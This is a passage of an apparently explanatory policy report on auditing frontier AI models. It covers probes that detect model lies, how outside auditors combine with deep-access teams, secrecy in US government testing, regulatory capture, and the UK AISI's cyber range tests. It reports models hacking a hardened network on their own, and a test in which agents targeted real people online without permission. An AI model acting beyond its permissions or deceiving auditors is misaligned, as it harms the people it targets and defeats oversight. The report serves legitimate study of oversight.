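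The amount of data that deeper access could replace varied with the model. On Mistral, the largest probe scored about 0.88 either with output probabilities and 3,000 transcripts or with one hidden layer and 180 transcripts, so access to the hidden layer cut the data needed by a factor of about 17. On Qwen, the same probe also scored 0.88 with output probabilities and 3,000 transcripts, but it scored 0.98 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. No amount of data tested in the experiment made up for that difference. A rule that sets the same access level for all models could therefore give auditors more access than they need to some models and too little to others.

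The probes scored much lower on types of lie they hadn't trained on, so an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception can't count on these high scores. With full access and all the data, the probe averaged 0.99 on the type of lie it had trained on and 0.67 on other types. On one of those other types, wrong answers to hazardous questions, it did no better than guessing for Llama and Mistral. More training data made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new types of lie, perhaps because they learned details of the old type.

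The study has other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters. The probes could not choose each question based on the last answer, as a human auditor would. Their deepest access was to activations, so the study does not measure the value of fine-tuning a model or searching its training data, which may have decided the original four-team game. Goyal and colleagues also drew their level curves from whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test cases. A real auditor doesn't know the right answers and so could not pick that run, which makes the averages a safer guide.

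### One deep team and forty outside groups

These experiments vary the depth of access but provide little evidence about how the number of examiners matters. A calculation with invented starting figures illustrates how the two interact.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which 60 show in its outputs and 40 can be found only with deep access. One team with deep access has time to cover half of each kind and finds 60 per cent of what it covers, so it finds 18 visible flaws and 12 hidden ones, or 30 in total.

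Forty outside groups see only outputs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given visible flaw. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

where p is each group's chance and n is the number of groups. Together they find about 52 of the 60 visible flaws. But if their methods overlap so much that the forty groups are worth only eight independent ones, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34, and they find about 20.

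The deep team has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given visible flaw, so the probability that it and n independent outside groups all miss that flaw is 0.7 × 0.95^n. Adding the 12 hidden flaws brings the combined total to about 67 flaws if the outside groups are independent, and 44 if they are equivalent to only eight independent groups. Matching the deep team's total of 30 flaws takes 14 independent outside groups.

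The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time. The deep team on its own finds 30 flaws in every row.

| Assumption | Outside groups, independent | Outside groups, worth eight | With deep team, independent | With deep team, worth eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 52 | 20 | 67 | 44 |
| Each group's chance is 1 per cent | 20 | 5 | 44 | 33 |
| Each group's chance is 10 per cent | 59 | 34 | 71 | 54 |
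| Only 10 flaws are hidden | 78 | 30 | 85 | 51 |
| 80 flaws are hidden | 17 | 7 | 42 | 35 |

The result depends mostly on each group's chance of success, the share of flaws that are hidden, and the overlap between groups. In the original example, the combined total would not exceed 72 even with unlimited outside groups.

Evidence on the chance of success is limited. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make an AI system fail. On average, 4.0 per cent of their attempts worked without help and 14.2 per cent worked with help from an AI assistant. These figures can't confirm the assumed 5 per cent, although they look close to it, because they measure the share of attempts that succeed, not the share of flaws that a person finds. Almost half of the participants (35) had no success with or without help. Forty groups might therefore include a few that find flaws and many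 that find nothing.

The calculation also treats all flaws as equally important and ignores false alarms. If the hidden flaws include a secret objective and the visible ones are mostly rude answers, the deep team's 12 hidden flaws could matter more than everything the outsiders find. False alarms weaken the case for using many examiners, because someone has to check every report. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems their AI auditor reported, and 60 per cent failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these failures described something real but small, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

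### How alike the examiners are

The difference between 52 flaws and 20 comes entirely from overlap. Liu and Yang measured overlap between runs of the same AI auditor. They ran it three times on each of their 24 flawed models, and the three runs always agreed on whether they found the flaw. Repeating the audit added no information on this point, so they counted the 72 runs as 24. The standard formula is

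effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. In their case ρ was 1. If forty groups examine one model, n and m are both 40, and a correlation of only 0.10 makes the groups worth about eight.

That conversion is rough because the formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, not how many different flaws a set of groups will find. Another approach assumes that some flaws are harder than others for every group to find, with difficulty following a beta distribution (a standard choice for varying probabilities). Under that assumption, the outside groups find about 33 flaws at a correlation of 0.10, and the correlation must reach about 0.26 before they find only 20. So the estimate of eight is pessimistic for a weak correlation but reasonable for a moderate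 one.

Anthropic's pooled results also suggest that its agents' runs overlapped a lot. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds is 43 per cent. Anthropic pooled many agents and reached 42 per cent. Some of the shortfall may have come from the difficulty of picking the right finding from the pooled results, but Anthropic also reports that its agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

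Human groups with different training probably overlap less than copies of one AI system, which are an extreme case. But forty groups that all delegate their testing to the same commercial model may not differ much from one group that runs it forty times.

The main argument for diversity among examiners is that a new method can be worse on average and still add more than another copy of the best one. In AuditBench, the auditor did slightly worse overall when it could read reports from Petri, an automated testing tool, than when it relied on chat alone. But it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 of 64 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded 60 times with chat alone and 37 times with Petri.

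Suppose an organiser has two runs to allocate and treats them as independent. Using one chat run and one Petri run instead of two chat runs raises the chance of finding the deferential behaviour at least once from 46 to 74 per cent. It lowers the chance for the animal-welfare behaviour only slightly, from more than 99 per cent to 97 per cent.

It can help to have examiners who work in different circumstances, as well as examiners who use different methods. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. A team with deep access that works only in a laboratory could miss such behaviour even though it has every tool the outsiders have. The calculation above does not account for this possibility.

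The argument also applies to teams with deep access. If a second such team in the example covers the same half of the flaws as the first, the two find 42 flaws between them. They find about 51 if the second team chooses its half at random, and 60 if it covers the half that the first team left out.

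## Classified testing in the United States

A second team with deep access adds the most when it knows what the first team examined. In the United States, this has become hard to learn because the federal government's main testing body has largely stopped publishing its findings.

### CAISI's agreements and the halt to its reports

The Commerce Department created that body, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining at the time that national security had been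 used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations."

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, where cleared testers can draw on secret knowledge. But NIST did not mention access to weights, activations or training data, so CAISI may have been asking better questions than outsiders could while still having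 mostly black-box access.

Five weeks later Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article and names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, and told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

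Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites this assessment in a letter to Lutnick. He also complains that CAISI no longer publishes on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the Action Plan. By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

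### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models, which take up less than a page of the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

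The classified process measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't publicly define that term. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would presumably fall below the threshold. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult the director of NIST.

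Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

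Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also notes. Press accounts often describe them as a period before public release, but the general public might have to wait longer. Trusted partners also have a different job from evaluators. A bank that gets early access is supposed to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, and the order includes no request for it to assess the model or publish anything.

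Developers can decline to take part, and the order bars reading this section as authorising mandatory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly provided for a 90-day review, which would have been mandatory according to TNW. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. However, the order attaches no penalty to being covered, so on paper this requires little of companies.

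Refusing may be harder in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warned that the scheme could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau relied on an export-control power that no one had ever used to control access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The directive was not based on the order's voluntary framework, but every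 company that later had to decide whether to volunteer knew about it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not disclose the contents, even though the order classifies only the benchmarking and the threshold. An official told Axios that the unclassified status of some details "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

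Some of the framework's contents leaked. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices would review the model in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026) adds in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. If that is right, the government will tend to see models when changing them is most expensive, and it will miss the early-stage problems that Apollo Research worries about.

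Leaving out open-weight models spares smaller companies a review, but some of them told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. It also means that the Chinese open-weight models that most worry policymakers in Washington go untested. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was already considering extending the testing to open models.

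Critics on both the left and right objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to do the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups wrote to the White House in September asking it to release the framework.

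### The records suit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over threats to democratic institutions, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the scheme. The group emphasised that it did not want the secret benchmark or threshold.

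The White House science office soon released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) found almost entirely redacted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The first page showed little except that two senior science and technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the correspondence. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

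The refusal came on 30 October, in a letter with an index of what the government was keeping back. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; privileged advice and deliberation |
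| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 act; confidential commercial information |

The index shows that messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early access before they had finished the rules for it. The government also says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received. This suggests that companies supply the pool from which the government picks, and that a university group that isn't already a customer has little chance of being in it. The government cited only the draft order as the framework's legal basis, and that draft dates from nine days before the president signed the final order.

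The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The exemption the government relies on covers only properly classified records. Either someone classified the framework later or the official was imprecise. The claim of privilege also looks doubtful for a finished document. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that agencies can't treat the rules they actually apply as mere deliberation. The privilege for presidential communications is broader, however, and might still cover the framework. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

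### The case for secrecy

Officials have explained little of this in public. The Daily Signal's sources mentioned national security and said the framework was still evolving. But there is a reasonable case for keeping much of the testing secret.

Secrecy could keep criminals from reusing the tools and instructions from a successful cyber test. It also protects the test itself, because developers might train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, or aim just below a known threshold. This second reason is weaker because the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, who have the most to gain from gaming the test.

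Classified knowledge can also improve the tests. The NSA may know of unpublished software flaws, or of techniques that a foreign intelligence service is currently using, and can check whether a model finds them too. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, calls the agency's expertise "critical" but also asks that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. Classified testing and publication are compatible, because the government could announce that a model had crossed the threshold, or that a safeguard had failed, without revealing the test questions.

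The other argument is that companies share more in confidence. A company that expects details of its unreleased model to become public may send the government a safer version, or nothing. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the main benefit of the order as an "early look" at powerful models, and a voluntary scheme can provide this only if companies are willing. But companies evidently tolerate some publication, at least when they have a say in the terms. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations before the halt, when it still published some reports. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research read roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, and they published a long analysis about six weeks after the incident.

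These arguments support secrecy about test questions, attack transcripts and companies' technical material. They are much weaker as reasons to keep the framework secret, because it concerns procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The case for withholding the list of trusted partners is stronger, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal that access. Publishing the selection criteria without the names would avoid most of that danger.

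### Regulatory capture and its channels

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. The few companies affected by a rule each have far more at stake than each member of the public does, so they work harder to shape it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a demanding standard of proof. A critic must show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Nobody has shown this for American testing of frontier models, but there is varying evidence for the ways it might happen.

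CAISI's agreements and the order's framework both rely on developers to volunteer their models. Developers can therefore refuse access, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending them. Three of the companies that would face review commented on the draft rules, and the trusted partners came from companies' customer lists. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press.

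OpenAI has proposed a design for its own overseer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan in which the company asked for a stronger CAISI and for federal law to override state AI laws. The company might sincerely want a competent tester, but it could also gain relief from state laws in exchange.

All of that is on the record, but there is no public evidence of a case in which testers softened a finding or dropped a question to keep a company friendly, as some suspect. The dependence is also mutual. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that AI companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", and the June directive to Anthropic showed how severe those steps could be.

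Officials may go easy on a company they hope to work for, and those who have worked for one may share its assumptions without noticing. The best-documented case in this field raised the opposite concern. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI and removed him after four days. Khanna writes that many people attribute the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's letter calls his departure a resignation in one place and cites reports of an ouster in another. The head of NIST has since run CAISI as acting director.

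The Associated Press mentions other departures from CAISI but does not say where people went, so any claim about a revolving door there is mostly guesswork. A ban on hiring from companies would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learned by working on one.

The evidence is strongest for direction by political leaders. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials ordered the halt to CAISI's reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The administration also asked developers not to give UK AISI new models before release but had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

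Elected leaders are entitled to set an agency's priorities, so political direction isn't necessarily capture. Some people argued to the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The danger is that leaders will shape the findings to suit friends or punish opponents. The government has mixed interests in this industry. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In an interview about the June directive, PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* described the government as a customer of Anthropic and potentially a future shareholder. An official could help or hurt a company by secretly deciding whether its model was covered or which of its customers got early access. Protect Democracy, in *Uncovering the Trump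 administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), suspects this kind of favouritism but has not shown that it affected a test.

The one known exception to the halt is CAISI's unflattering assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Publishing it while staying silent about American models also looks suspicious, but it can be explained innocently. Anyone could already download Kimi K3, so the assessment broke no confidentiality agreement with an American company and revealed no secrets about an unreleased model.

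### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, without outside validation. She argues that no independent expert could notice if the benchmark were faulty. She adds that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

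The order is a little less clear than this. It tells three agencies to build the benchmark together, and the sentence giving the NSA director the final determination could refer to the threshold, individual models or both. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, like Liu, reads it as giving the director the final decision on each model. But Liu's objection also holds on a narrower reading, because all three agencies belong to the same administration and none has to show its work to anyone outside.

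Liu's criticism applies even if the NSA acts in good faith. If the benchmark relies on a type of attack that was important in 2025, the NSA could pass a new model as below the threshold because it is mediocre at that attack, even though it is excellent at something newer. Researchers who saw the model's other abilities might point out the mismatch if the benchmark were published, but if it is secret, the NSA has to realise for itself that its test is outdated. Liu's main remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres with the necessary clearances as independent assessors.

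The NSA also has its own interests. Its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems, and The Daily Signal noted a report in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's powerful hacking model. An agency that benefits from a model may see its risks differently from a hospital that has to defend against it. There is no evidence that this has affected a decision, but a second assessor without the same stake would be a useful check.

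### Whether secrecy makes capture likelier

Secrecy makes capture harder to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest tester would report a serious problem in 30 per cent of models and a captured tester in only 10 per cent. Over 40 published evaluations, the honest tester would report about 12 problems and the captured one about 4. An honest tester would report four or fewer in only about one in 400 such series, so anyone with a rough idea of the true rate could tell the two apart. If neither publishes anything, the public cannot tell from the lack of results whether a tester is honest or captured.

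Secrecy probably also makes capture more likely. Officials who are tempted to soften a finding will weigh the company's gratitude against the chance of exposure, so for the same gain, more of them will give in if exposure is less likely. Public criticism also counters lobbying, and critics can't easily object to a rule they have never read. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the suit, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and that it also invites avoidable mistakes.

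Secrecy can prevent capture, but this depends on who is kept from knowing. A secret ballot protects voters because anyone who might bribe or threaten them can't check how they voted. A classified threshold could work similarly if companies never learned it. The American framework does nearly the opposite, because the participating companies know the rules while the public and smaller competitors don't. A company that wanted to reward or punish an official would often know enough to do so.

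Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified programmes that the public cannot see, so a captured agency would have to fool them as well. But when Protect Democracy sued in September, it stated that Congress had not seen the rules either. A judge in the records suit can ask to read the seven pages in private, and might then be the first person outside the executive branch and the invited companies to check them against the reasons for withholding them.

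## The UK AI Security Institute: a government evaluator that publishes

UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, also tests unreleased models with their safeguards switched off, but it has kept publishing its findings. In the second half of 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models could take over a well-defended network, that AI agents had targeted real people during one of its tests, and that a setup error had made its hardest test easier than intended. A government body can evidently disclose a lot about dangerous capabilities without helping attackers much. But UK AISI sees a new model before release only if the company agrees, and in September 2026 the US government also tried to have a say in whether it gets that access.

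### A research body, not a regulator

The British government set up the institute in November 2023 as a research organisation inside a government department. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in British AI regulation.

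The AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, if the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI is right. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. In its first two years, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its research covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, among other subjects.

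Companies often give the institute a model only days before release, sometimes with the safeguards disabled. This access is mostly AL1, the shallowest of the three levels defined by Charnock and colleagues. For many of its tests, then, the institute's advantage over a university group is earlier and less restricted access, rather than a closer look at the model's internals. It can also call on other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks.

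### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack on its own, combining many steps and recovering when one fails. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the network was weakly defended, and the testers had deliberately left a way through it.

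The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no guidance beyond that goal.

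The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, or about a third of the model's median time and cost.

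Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that the model succeeds at least 78 per cent of the time under these conditions, but they do not prove that it always succeeds. If its true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be p^12, which falls below 5 per cent when p is less than about 0.78.

The result depends heavily on the test conditions, however. The safeguards were disabled, so the test measured what the models can do, not what a customer could get the public version to do. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, so the result is not evidence that a model could avoid detection. Zorz also notes that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, that its software updates dated from before September, and that one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

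The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test therefore can't show that the models would have broken in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

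The error matters less for the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same foothold, its failures show that the foothold alone was not enough. The institute acknowledges that the older model might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. It also calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

Progress since April is harder to measure because the two ranges differ in many ways. The institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. Even so, it had expected the new range to remain difficult for some time, and two models solved it the first time they tried.

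### What outsiders can check

The report on the test is much more open than anything CAISI has published on an American model since the halt, but readers still depend on the institute for the central facts.

| Part of the result | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity | Check it in the company's own published documents |
| The statistics and the stated limits | Check whether the conclusions follow from them |
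| The network was well defended | Take some comfort from the outside builder and the NCSC's review, though the NCSC is also part of the government |
| The number of successes, the times and the costs | Trust the institute |
| No human helped the models | Trust the institute |
| The same result would occur again | Wait for another body with similar access, because the public has neither the range nor the models without their safeguards |

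Readers also don't know who did the work, because the page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits a team without naming individuals. Because OpenAI gave access voluntarily, it could in principle have insisted on seeing the report first.

The arguments for keeping test questions and attack transcripts secret also apply to the range and the full records of the runs, especially because the institute plans to test other companies' models on the same range. A cleared expert from another country could check the records without making them public, and could have looked for mistakes like the setup error. No outside reader could have found that error, so the institute's disclosure of it is some evidence of its honesty, but doesn't rule out other errors.

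### What the findings have changed

Companies seem to act on what the institute tells them privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access.

But the published report can't have caused those safeguards, because it came out too late. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its "Critical" rating on 17 November, and the institute published its findings on 1 December. OpenAI may have used early results from the test, or it may have planned the safeguards anyway.

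The findings support the rating. One of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, and the test measured this almost directly. A developer's own risk rating is more credible when an outside body has tested the same ability. However, agreement was easy here because OpenAI had already chosen its highest category. A finding that a company had rated its model too low would be a better test of the institute's influence.

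An earlier publication had clearer effects. In August the AI Security Institute reported the incident mentioned above, in which agents acted without permission on the live internet. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent targeted real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then some agents had been active for a sustained period.

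OpenAI published its own account of this and another incident. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the company would review how it works with outside testers and assess their requests for internet access. The AI Security Institute also changed its practice. It described new security measures for its evaluations on 1 October, and the models in the Zero Energy test had no internet access. This made the test safer but less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools.

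It is harder to trace an effect on government policy. After the December result, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a set of measures in October in which the institute had a part, and on 30 November the government published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The institute plainly has ministers' attention, but this does not show that a particular test led to a particular decision.

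### Tools and grants for other researchers

The institute gives away some of the software it uses. Its main tool, Inspect, is an open-source framework that sends tasks to a model, lets the model use other programs and scores the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. A university group that uses the same framework can rerun a published test on a public model without rebuilding the software, which makes disagreements easier to resolve.

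A newer tool, optstop, saves money by continuing a test while the results are uncertain and stopping it once they are precise enough. Estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs if the true rate is 50 per cent, but only about 35 if it is 90 per cent. A group that planned 96 runs for every task would waste almost two-thirds of the runs on each task with a 90 per cent success rate.

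The institute also makes grants. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, pays outside researchers to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. Grants and free software give academics more capacity to study models, but they don't oblige any company to give academics access to an unreleased one. That lack of access is the main obstacle to a study like Zero Energy. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000 at the median cost, which many university groups could afford, but they lack a suitable range and a version of the model without its safeguards.

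### The American request for first access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of partners on 1 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a Financial Times report that the company had not let UK AISI test the model first, although comparable American organisations had access. According to the newspaper, no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider shift towards protectionism. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

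A Cabinet Office spokesperson played this down in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly also involved in the halt to CAISI's reports. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and justified the policy "because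 they're American companies". The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took these to be the models in question.

The White House formally asked only to review models first. But if a company finishes a model a week before launch and the American review takes that week, the British testers get no access before release, and their findings come too late to affect the launch.

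On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times. But a month later the institute was testing an unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra, so access had resumed for at least OpenAI's models.

The episode led Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, to argue that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years is "unserious".

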